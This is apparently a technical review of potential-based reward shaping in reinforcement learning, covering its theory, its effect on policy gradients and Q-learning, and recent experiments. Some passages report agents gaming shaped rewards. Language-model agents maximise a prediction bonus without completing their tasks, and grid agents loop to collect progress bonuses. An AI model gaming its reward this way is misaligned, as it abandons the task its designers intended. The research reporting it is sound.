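Bonuses that aren't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular environment. The theorem guarantees that each one changes the best policy in some environment, but that may not be the designer's. If all the crates are heavy, and calling straight away is the best first move in any case, the bonus of 0.3 rewards the robot for something the best policy already does. In the earlier five-cell corridor, a bonus for each step to the right left the best policy unchanged as long as it stayed below roughly 0.27. The designer has to know these facts about the environment to be sure that either bonus is safe, but doesn't need them to be sure that a potential-based reward is.

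The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so it can use any three states, with direct jumps between them. Real designers usually know more. Someone who trains a robot on a grid knows that it can't teleport to the far corner, even if the position of the walls is uncertain. One might hope that such partial knowledge would widen the choice of shaping rewards.

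Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing which transitions might be possible doesn't give the designer any safe shaping rewards beyond potential-based ones. They require the shaping reward to be safe in every environment that fits the designer's list of possible transitions. The result holds if, wherever a state has two possible successors, the list allows different actions to lead to them. Their proof takes two endless paths from the same start and builds an environment in which the learner can choose freely between them. If the two paths had different totals of shaping reward, a learner with no task reward would prefer one of them, although they were equally good in the original task. So all paths from a given start must have the same total, which is only possible if F comes from a potential.

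The condition can fail when the goal depends on another agent. If the robot can only wait after calling, none of its actions determines whether the helper arrives. For such a task, the stronger theorem does not establish whether other safe rewards exist.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

The proof with two paths uses a task reward of 0. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so a shaping reward F that preserves the optimal policies in every task must keep every policy optimal here too. F on its own must therefore give every policy the same expected return. Adding F to any other task reward then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. As Jenner and colleagues point out, an additive reward that always preserves the best policies therefore always preserves the full ranking of policies as well.

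For a single known environment, the two guarantees are not equivalent. Skalse and Abate (2022) describe both in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study the reverse problem, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour and needs to know which rewards would lead to the same behaviour.

If we only need to preserve the optimal policies, we can choose almost any rewards that keep the best actions best. In the four-cell corridor, a reward of 0 for each step right and −1 for each step left would work, but it changes the order of the other policies. Suppose one learner wastes its first step against the wall, while another walks to cell 3, steps back once and then finishes. The first learner scores higher under the task reward, 0.729 to 0.656. Under the new reward, the second scores higher, −0.81 to −1, because its mistake comes later and the penalty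 is discounted more. Such a reward is also of little use for training, since the designer must already know the best action in every state.

Far fewer changes to the reward preserve the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when three operations, in any order, turn one into the other. The first is potential-based shaping. The second is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which only changes the units. The third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

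The crate robot gives an example of the third operation. If the helper responds to one call in ten, a reward of 0.02 for every call and a reward of 0.2 for every call that brings the helper both average 0.02 per call, so they lead to the same ranking. But if the helper starts responding to half of the calls, the second reward averages 0.1 per call and the two are no longer equivalent.

Potential-based shaping has no such dependence, because neither the telescoping proof nor the Bellman proof uses the transition probabilities. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this property to make learned reward functions easier for people to read. It treats rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping as interchangeable, even if the environment later changes, and uses a neural network to search for the potential that gives the simplest version of the reward.

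## How shaping speeds learning when the total reward is unchanged

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. It can still speed learning because the potentials cancel only over a complete episode. A method that learns from single steps or short stretches can use them before its first success, but they give no new guidance to a method that judges actions by complete episodes.

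### The exact gradient stays the same

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for the policy's expected return on the task reward. With shaping, the expected return becomes

J′(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the starting state. Since θ has no influence on where an episode starts, the last term is a constant and the gradient stays the same: ∇J′ = ∇J. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same equation to show that shaping preserves the best policy even if that policy chooses its actions at random.

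For the crate robot, J′ = p · h · g − Φ(s₀), so ∂J′/∂p is still h · g for any choice of potential. This is 0.02 with the unreliable helper and 0 with the helper who never responds.

### A group of failures

GRPO estimates this gradient from a group of attempts. Suppose the robot makes eight attempts from a state with potential 0.2, and all eight end in failure at a terminal state. Each return is 0 without shaping and −0.2 with it. In both cases every return equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0, even if one attempt called the helper and another drove in circles.

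A designer can force an update by giving each step its own shaping reward instead of the sum over all steps. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a language model writes two tokens and the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the first token gets +1 and the second gets −1. The total is 0, but the update makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. This is not guaranteed to raise the chance of success, because credit assigned this way need not match the gradient of the return.

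In practice, shaping can stop agents from learning the task. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and rewarded each improvement in how well they predicted their next observation. GRPO usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and here the software pooled the rewards of individual steps. When every attempt in a group failed, little except the shaping rewards varied, so the division scaled them up to full size however small they were. Agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks, and a tenfold change in the size of the shaping reward made no difference. Without the division, they did about as well as agents with no shaping. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this reward, because its "potential" depended on the agent's own predictions.

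### The potential as a baseline

Many policy-gradient methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, known as the *reward-to-go*, because an action can't affect earlier rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, work out what shaping does to this quantity. The telescoping now starts from the current state s_t, so the shaped reward-to-go is

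G_t − Φ(s_t)

where G_t is the discounted task reward from step t onwards. The potential is therefore a *baseline*, an amount subtracted from the return that is the same for every action in the state.

A baseline has no effect on the average gradient. Suppose the robot calls with probability p. To estimate ∂J/∂p, a learner multiplies the reward-to-go by 1/p if the robot called and by −1/(1 − p) if it didn't. The baseline's average contribution is

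−Φ · [ p · 1/p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) ] = −Φ · (1 − 1) = 0

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives the general version of this argument for tasks without discounting.

Shaping changes the gradient estimate from each episode. Suppose the agent calls for help with probability p = 0.05, the potential is 0.2 and the helper never responds. The estimate is then −4 in each episode with a call and about +0.21 in each episode without one. The policy changes after every episode, but the changes average to zero.

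With the unreliable helper, the average is still the correct 0.02, but the variance of the estimate rises from 0.40 to 1.08, so the learner would need about 2.7 times as many episodes for the same precision. This potential is far too high, since the robot's true expected return is only 0.001. A potential close to the true value can reduce the variance, as a critic does. Schulman and colleagues note that weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

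In a related result, Nie and colleagues prove that, with their fixed reference, the average update from groups where every attempt fails is proportional to the gradient of the success probability.

### What a single step reveals

After k steps of an unfinished episode, the shaping rewards add up to γ^k Φ(s_k) − Φ(s₀). This total depends on the state the learner has reached, so shaping gives a signal to methods that compare actions after only a few steps.

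Shaping can teach a Q-learner which action is better before it has ever reached the goal. In the four-cell corridor, with potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0 and γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 1 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. A step left into the wall leaves the learner in cell 1 and gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02. If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, trying left and then right changes their estimates to −0.01 and 0.125, so the learner now prefers the step towards the goal. Without shaping, both estimates would still be 0.

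The two shaping rewards differ by 0.27, but the true values of the actions differ by only 0.081. The early signal is too strong because the learner's estimates for the next state are still 0. The table shows what happens once the estimates are correct, first for the ordinary corridor and then for one where a wall blocks the goal.

| From cell 1 | Step right | Step left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
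| Shaping reward alone | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Final value, goal reachable | 0.610 | 0.529 | 0.081 |
| Final value, goal blocked | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The early preference for stepping right is therefore temporary. Further learning removes it if the goal is out of reach, but if the learner reaches the goal, the task reward provides a lasting incentive to step right.

### Shaping as a better starting point

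*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial Q-values. One learner starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards. A second learner, with the same learning rate, receives no shaping rewards, but every entry for state s in its table starts at Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout.

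The proof compares the corrections for one step. The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's entries are larger by the potential of their state, so its error is

r + γ max [ Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so we can move it outside the max, which makes the two expressions identical. The tables start out differing by Φ(s) and change by the same amounts, so they always differ by Φ(s). In the corridor, the second learner's estimates for cell 1 both start at 0.2. After one try of each action, they are 0.325 and 0.19, each 0.2 above the first learner's 0.125 and −0.01.

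The two learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as they do under the usual rules, such as picking the highest estimate, picking it except for occasional random actions, or applying a softmax. They would differ under a rule that chose actions in proportion to their estimates. The second learner would step right 63% of the time, while the first couldn't apply the rule because one of its estimates is negative.

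Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and similar methods, and concludes that with a table of states, a designer should set the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks. A designer can't set a network's estimates one by one, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

The equivalence also explains how shaping can slow learning. Suppose every cell except the goal has a potential of −1. Each ordinary step then gives −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. If the learner first steps into the wall, its estimate for that action rises above 0, while the estimate for any untried action stays at 0. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate will then walk into the wall forever. With potentials of +1, each ordinary step gives −0.1, so trying an action lowers its estimate and the learner moves on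 to untried ones.

Both sets of potentials treat every cell except the goal alike, but one is equivalent to starting values that are too low and the other to starting values that are too high. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when values start too low, a learner may need exponentially many steps, relative to the size of the problem, to find the goal. High starting values reduce this to a polynomial number if actions have predictable results. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use the link between potentials and starting values to improve learning by adding a constant to the potential.

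### What happens once the critic has caught up

Actor-critic methods also learn from partial episodes. After each step, they calculate the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the critic's estimate. A positive error makes the action more likely. With shaping, the critic has to learn the shaped values, which are V − Φ. Once it has done so, the error becomes

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = δ

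Every potential cancels, so the policy receives the same update as without shaping. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) states this identity and its conditions: the potential must be 0 at terminal states, the critic must estimate the remaining value correctly when a time limit cuts an episode off, and the software must not rescale the rewards.

Shaping therefore guides the learner mainly while the critic's estimates are still wrong. In the corridor, if those estimates start at 0, the error is initially 0.25 for stepping right from cell 1 and −0.02 for stepping left. If the learner never succeeds, the estimates eventually reach −0.2 for cell 1 and −0.5 for cell 2. The error for stepping right is then 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.2 = 0, and the error for stepping left is also 0. By then, the policy may have shifted enough towards the goal to reach it occasionally,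 so the task reward can guide further learning.

How much guidance the policy gets also depends on how far ahead the method looks before it relies on the critic. Schulman and colleagues control this with a parameter λ. At λ = 0, the method evaluates an action using a single error, and at λ = 1 it uses the full reward-to-go. Suppose the critic is 0 everywhere, and one learner steps from cell 1 to cell 2, then returns to cell 1 and stays there, while another never leaves cell 1. The advantage estimates for their first actions differ by 0.27 at λ = 0, by 0.0135 at λ = 0.95 and by 0 at λ = 1.

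Schulman and colleagues show that setting λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. This bias is usually a drawback, but it also lets a potential guide the policy early on. They also point out that their method is a form of shaping, with the learned critic as the potential and a steeper discount of γλ. A designer's potential adds knowledge the critic doesn't have yet.

That knowledge may include things the learner can't see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated potentials from the full map of a maze, while their agent saw only a few cells around it. This gives the agent extra information through the reward, but it makes prediction harder for the critic, which must predict V − Φ without access to the position that Φ depends on.

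### How much faster learning can be

One way to measure how much shaping helps is Laud and DeJong's reward horizon, the number of decisions a learner must look ahead to identify the best action. Over H steps, the shaped return is the task reward from those steps plus γ^H Φ(s_H), minus a constant. The learner therefore judges a short plan by its task reward and the potential of its final state. If the potentials rank those final states well, the learner can identify the best action by looking only a few steps ahead.

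In the four-cell corridor, the horizon from cell 1 falls from three steps to one, because each shaping reward already favours the right action. With two actions there are 2^H possible plans of length H, so the learner compares two plans instead of eight. In a fifty-cell corridor, good potentials would reduce the number of plans from 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, to two.

Laud and DeJong add a second condition, that the best plan's advantage over the alternatives must not be too small compared with the random variation in their returns. An unreliable helper makes this condition hard to meet, because most calls for help fail even when calling is the best choice.

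Their algorithm tries every plan within the horizon, but only from states in the *critical region*, which are roughly those that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit. For a fixed horizon, the number of episodes grows only slightly faster than the size of this region. They also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated walker, which learned faster the sooner it received its shaping rewards. The theory covers shaping rewards of any form, but a potential-based reward shortens the horizon only if its potentials are informative.

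*Unpacking Reward Shaping* measures the benefit by the number of states a learner can ignore. Gupta and colleagues start from the exploration algorithm UCBVI, which adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. They give it a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's best possible value, and a factor β such that the true value is never more than βṼ. The modified algorithm uses a smaller bonus in less promising parts of the environment and caps its value estimates at βṼ.

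Suppose a learner starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left end. If βṼ is low enough on the right-hand side, the learner needs only a few visits there before even its most optimistic estimate of the value of going right falls below the value of going left. It then stops going right, so it doesn't explore any of the cells beyond that point.

The proof uses *regret*, the total return lost by not following the best policy from the start. Over T episodes, the main part of the regret bound grows with the square root of T and depends only on the states that remain after the others are ruled out. The regret from ruling out those other states grows only with the logarithm of T. In simulations, the benefit was large in the two-sided corridor and smaller in a corridor with the start at one end, where few states could be ruled out. Moderate errors in Ṽ did little harm, but large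 ones slowed learning where only a few routes led to the goal.

This supports the idea that a rough guess at state values can save a lot of exploration, but it isn't a theorem about potential-based rewards, because the algorithm never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The simulations also built Ṽ by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

### What the robot gains when it needs a helper

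Suppose the crate robot's starting state has a potential of 0.2 and the state after a call has a potential of 0.5. If the robot doesn't call, the episode ends in failure. If it does call, the next step ends the episode, with success at probability h · g. The first shaping reward is 0.25 for calling and −0.2 for not calling, whoever the helper is. The final values depend on the helper:

| Helper | Chance of success after a call | Final value of calling | Final value of not calling |
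|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.4 | 0.160 | −0.200 |
| Unreliable | 0.02 | −0.182 | −0.200 |
| Never responds | 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

With the responsive helper, the robot rarely succeeded because it called for help in only one episode in 400. If early shaping rewards raise that to one in two, the success rate rises from one episode in 1,000 to one in five. The robot then receives the task reward often enough to keep calling after the potentials stop contributing.

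If the helper never responds, Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 also favours calling at first. Its estimate for calling is 0.125 after one unanswered call, 0.075 after the second and −0.006 after the third, which is below the starting estimate of 0 for not calling. With more experience of both actions, their estimates approach −0.2 and the preference disappears, so shaping leads to a few extra calls but no deliveries.

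Learning to call the unreliable helper is harder because calling is better by only 0.018. The robot may lose its early preference for calling before it has seen enough successes to learn that calling is better. A potential can lead the robot to make the request sooner, but a lasting preference for asking can come only from the helper's responses.

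## Choosing the potential, and what experiments show

Any fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but only some potentials make learning faster. A potential can be based on distances, subgoals or optimal values, which require progressively more knowledge about the task. One newer method takes the potential from the learner's own estimates and another takes it from a vision-language model, so nobody has to supply that knowledge by hand.

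### Distance to the goal

The simplest potential is minus the distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues tested it in 1999 on a square grid, in an experiment that Klassen describes. The learner started in the corner opposite the goal, and every step cost 1. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so a learner heading for the goal gained roughly 0.8 cells per step. They therefore set

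Φ(s) = −d/0.8

where d is the number of rows plus columns still to cross. A cell eight moves from the goal gets a potential of −10, which is about what the remaining steps will cost. They also tried half this potential. In grids like this, a suitable potential greatly improved training efficiency, according to Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*.

Those grids had no walls. If a wall stands between the learner and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards steps up to the wall and penalises the detour around it. Using the length of the shortest open path avoids this, but the designer needs a map to calculate it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a study of drones flying at 9 metres per second, in which no flights succeeded with a reward based on straight-line distance and 43.75% succeeded with one based on the shortest path. The rewards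 in that study were not potential-based, however, so it doesn't show which distance makes the better potential.

A potential can also be based on the wrong distance. If it depends on the crate robot's distance to the loading bay, the robot gets positive feedback for driving there without the crate. The crate's distance to the bay is a better choice, but it stays the same until the helper has come, so it can't guide the robot towards asking for help.

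### Completed subgoals

When a task has stages, the potential can count how many are complete. Ng and colleagues placed four numbered flags on the grid and required the learner to collect them in order before going to the goal. Their potential was

Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 assumes that the learner is, on average, halfway through the current stage. With t = 50, the potential rises from −45 with no flags to −35 with one and −5 with all four. Since there was no discounting, each flag gave a shaping reward of 10 and every step between flags gave 0.

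This needs a list of subgoals, and the state has to record which ones the learner has completed. The list can be wrong, a problem that *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) addresses for long tasks with sparse rewards. Even a correct list gives no guidance within a stage, so the learner still has to find each flag by exploring. For the crate robot, the stages could include the helper's arrival, which the robot doesn't control.

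Designers often give a separate bonus for each subgoal instead. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such rewards for small grid tasks. In one task, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the model revised its reward using feedback from short training runs. But rewards written in a single attempt sometimes lowered success, from 99.8% to 85.3% in a smaller version of the key task and from 64.4% to 38.2% in a task with lava. One common fault was "reward flooding", in which the extra rewards accumulate whether or not the agent finishes. Giving each bonus only once prevents this, but Wang and colleagues point out that a one-off bonus can still change which route is best. A potential adds the same bonus at the flag but subtracts it by the end of the episode.

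### The optimal value function

The ideal potential is V*, the highest expected return from each state. In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first three cells and 0 for the goal. If these are the potentials, the learner receives the following total rewards:

| From cell | Step right | Step left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
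| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.190 |

With V* as the potential, the shaped reward r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) is, on average, the action's advantage under the optimal policy. This average is 0 for a correct step and negative for a mistake, by the amount of long-run reward the mistake loses. The learner can therefore judge an action from its immediate reward, without carrying information back from the goal. When outcomes are random, it has to average over several tries.

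But a designer who knows V* has already solved the task. For the crate robot, V* after a call is the chance of success from that state, so the designer would have to know how likely help is. If help never comes, V* is 0 everywhere and the ideal potential adds nothing to the reward.

A designer can instead solve a simplified version of the task and use its values as the potential. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) generated potentials automatically from an abstract model that leaves out detail. On a navigation task and three Atari games, a simple neural network trained with these potentials performed as well as the convolutional networks normally used for images. However, the values can be wrong if the abstraction omits something important. For example, if a simplified warehouse task assumes that the helper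 always comes, the value of every call will be too high.

Even using V* as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tests this with Q-learning on a 25 by 25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the learner failed to converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. A nonzero starting value within 0.01 of zero removed that delay.

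Starting values of −1 are too low, so even a wrong action can look better than the untried ones after one try, and the learner repeats it. With starting values of 1, each action's estimated value drops at first when the learner tries it, so the learner has to try all of them, often several times.

### The learner's own estimates

A value-based learner already keeps an estimate of V*, so it could use its current estimate as the potential. Adamczyk and colleagues call this bootstrapped reward shaping. The potential is

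Φ(s) = η · max Q(s, ·)

where η is a scale that the designer chooses, and it changes whenever the Q-values do. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, so Adamczyk and colleagues proved convergence separately, for a table of values and for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Within this range, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times V* and the best policy stays the same.

With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In their experiments on 40 Atari games, the best overall value of η was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit, so the proof doesn't cover the results. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. For each game, they also compared the best of six non-zero scales with no shaping. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, and more than doubled in five of those. Scores fell in six games, which means none of the scales helped there. Because the best scale was chosen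 after seeing the scores, with only five runs per scale, the gains look somewhat larger than a designer could expect from a scale fixed in advance.

This potential contains no knowledge that the learner lacks. For the simplest method, which learns state values one step at a time, the correction with shaping is

α [ r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) ] = α(1 + η) [ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The right-hand side is ordinary learning with a higher learning rate and a smaller reward. Methods that learn action values behave in a more complicated way, but they have the same limitation when rewards are sparse. If a table of Q-values starts at 0 and the learner has never succeeded, the potential is 0 everywhere and so is the shaping reward. The crate robot would therefore get no shaping reward before its first delivery. Once a network's estimates vary, the shaping reward reflects their errors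 as well as what the network has learned.

### Judgements by a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can supply outside knowledge without a hand-written formula. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, needed only a short description of the goal and pictures of the task. They gave the model pairs of pictures from a simulated robot arm's training and asked which was closer to the goal. They trained a second network to score each picture consistently with these choices, mapped the scores to the range from 0 to 0.9, and used them as the potential. Labelling and retraining continued as the arm explored.

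The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and they were often wrong. Always choosing the picture in the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. The models were right 75.3% of the time for opening a microwave and 59.4% for pressing a button, but only 47.7% for opening a drawer and 48.5% for opening a door. In the four tabletop tasks, which included the button, drawer and door, the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whichever order the pictures came in.

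Shaping with these potentials still improved on the success-only reward in all five tasks where accuracy was better than chance, and in the button task it beat a detailed reward written by people. Müller and Kudenko also tested an existing method that adds the learned score directly to the task reward. It did about as well as shaping in two of the five tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. Errors in a potential can slow learning, but unlike errors in a directly added reward, they can't make the wrong behaviour optimal.

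To find out how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the right answer and gave the wrong one at a chosen rate. Over 20 runs per setting on the door task, learning was clearly more efficient once at least 60% of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, learners did worse than the unshaped baseline at first but later overtook it, even with every label wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that an irrelevant potential may still make the arm explore more. If so, an improvement over a success-only baseline doesn't prove that the potential contained useful knowledge, and a fair test should include a potential trained on random labels.

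A picture can also leave out some facts. A fixed camera may not show whether the gripper is touching a handle, and a picture of the crate robot waiting wouldn't show whether a helper is on its way.

### Scale and constant shifts

Doubling a potential or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best, provided the potential of terminal states stays at zero. Both changes still affect learning, because they determine whether an action looks better or worse than the learner's starting estimates.

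*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* works this out for Q-learning. Suppose every estimate starts at the same value Q₀. The first time the learner tries an action, the estimate rises only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

When Q₀ is 0, this means that positive rewards raise an estimate and negative rewards lower it. With a success-only reward, reaching the goal gives 1 − Φ(s), which should be positive, so potentials must be below 1. Müller and Kudenko capped their learned potential at 0.9 for this reason. Ending the episode in failure gives −Φ(s), which should be negative, so potentials must also be above 0.

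The corridor's potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 meet both requirements. If the designer doubles them, entering the goal from cell 3 gives a shaped reward of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Entering the goal is still the best choice, but the first time the learner does so, it lowers its value estimate for that step.

Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential changes the reward for each ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c and for the last step by −c. This can correct for unsuitable starting Q-values. With a success-only reward, the right constant is −Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value. This fits Wiewiora's result that a potential acts like an addition to the starting Q-values, since the constant then cancels Q₀. In grid experiments with starting values of −1, 0 and 1, only the matching constant led to convergence within 250,000 steps.

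Adding a constant to the potentials can also offset a fixed reward for every step. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives −1. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 from the potentials adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels the penalty. A neural network learned the best policies with this shift. The only other setting that solved the task reliably had no shift.

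The drawback of the shift is that the step that ends an episode gains 100. This is harmless if the episode can end only at the goal. But in a grid task with a reward of −1 per step, the software also set the potential to zero when time ran out, and some runs kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out. The other runs converged very quickly.

Shaping can also penalise correct steps when each one raises the potential only slightly. Suppose a corridor has 200 cells, the potential rises evenly from 0 to about 1, and γ = 0.99. Each step towards the goal raises the potential by 0.005 and gives a shaping reward of 0.00495 − 0.01Φ(s). This is negative in the second half of the corridor, so correct steps there look worse than actions the learner hasn't tried. The 2025 paper's remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32 raised to the power of the original potential.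 Every step forward then gives a positive shaping reward, and the designer can divide all the potentials by a constant to keep them below 1.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on a complex robot, also found that the main benefit of a potential was how it responded to changes in the scale of the rewards. The experiment trained a simulated humanoid to run, with three added rewards for an upright body, a set height and symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot received each reward at every step for good posture. In the potential-based version, it received only the change in each reward from one step to the next.

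Potential-based rewards made learning only slightly faster. This makes sense because the robot already received a reward at every step for matching the commanded speed, so it didn't have to wait long for a first success. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed far less with potential-based rewards than with direct ones. A heavily weighted direct reward for staying upright did particular harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Potential-based rewards also let the robot depart further from the designer's guess about height. With a target of 0.60 metres, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards and 0.639 metres with potential-based ones.

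These results don't test the exact theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula after finding that it made training unstable. They acknowledged that this gives up strict policy invariance.

### Shortest paths against straight lines

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, using the exact formula and changing only the reward. They pre-registered it, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs. Their agent learned with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, in two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both tasks, the agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through the only opening in a barrier, which was a wall in the easier task and a line of lava in the harder one. Touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed in every episode.

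The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells around it. The task reward was 0 for failure and between 0.1 and 1 for success, with faster routes earning more. An episode ended after 324 steps if the agent had not finished.

Both potentials were minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, so they began at −1. One used the straight-line distance and the other the shortest path around obstacles. As a control, some agents instead received a bonus whenever the straight-line distance fell and no penalty when it rose. With ten random seeds per condition, there were 160 runs of three million steps each. The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training:

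| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path | Progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping. The evidence that it beat no shaping was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and stronger with the narrower view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in the lava task, and it slowed learning in the wall task with the narrower view (p = 0.002).

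The unshaped agent's failures explain why the shortest path helped. After about the first 100,000 steps, it rarely died in the lava. It mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those episodes it had never crossed the line. It needed guidance towards the opening, where the shortest path leads. In the wall task, the unshaped agent was already close to full success, so shaping had little to improve.

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned either task, although the bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential. An agent could step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again, and collect up to 0.118 every six actions. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0 after discounting, which is more than reaching the goal is worth. The trained agents went in loops in almost every episode.

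#### More deaths early in training

In the lava task, both potentials had the side effect of leading the agent into lava more often. Over the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 22.5% of the unshaped agent's episodes ended in lava, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. With the narrower view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase from the formula. Lava is a terminal state with a potential of 0, while every other cell has a negative potential, so stepping into lava gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for a step into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but a new learner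 responds to the immediate reward.

They also tried lowering the potential of cells next to the lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and the formula suggests why. A lower potential reduces the reward for stepping into such a cell but increases the reward for the next step, into the lava. It also penalises entering the opening, which has lava beside it.

Potentials between 0 and 1 would remove the positive reward for dying, in line with the requirements for Q-learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test such a potential in the lava task, so it is unknown whether it would reduce early deaths.

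#### Runs that never learned

With the narrow view, three of the ten shortest-path runs in the wall task never learned, and their agents went in loops until time ran out. The other seven ended with success rates of at least 0.94, and every unshaped run learned.

One possible cause was the small reward that a negative potential gives for doing nothing. If the agent starts at distance B from the goal and stays at distance b, it receives 0.01b/B per step. Over a full episode at the starting distance, this adds up to 3.24 before discounting. In the failed runs, the agent collected more reward when an episode timed out than when it reached the goal, about 2.5 to 2.8 compared with 2.1. Discounting removes this advantage in theory, but the advantage could still influence training.

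To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, so that the agent received a small penalty for standing still. As expected, this also reduced the reward for the final step into the goal. Two of the ten new runs still never learned, and the average area was 0.61, against 0.65 before. After 500,000 steps, half of the runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of episodes. The reward for doing nothing therefore can't be the whole explanation.

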